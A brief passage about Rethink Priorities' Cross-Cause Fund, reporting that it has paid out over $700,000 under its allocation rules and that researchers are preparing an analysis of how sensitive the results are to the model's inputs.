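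Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* reports that the fund has since paid out more than $700,000 on this basis. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of rules affects who gets the money, and they are preparing a detailed analysis of how sensitive the results are to the model's inputs.
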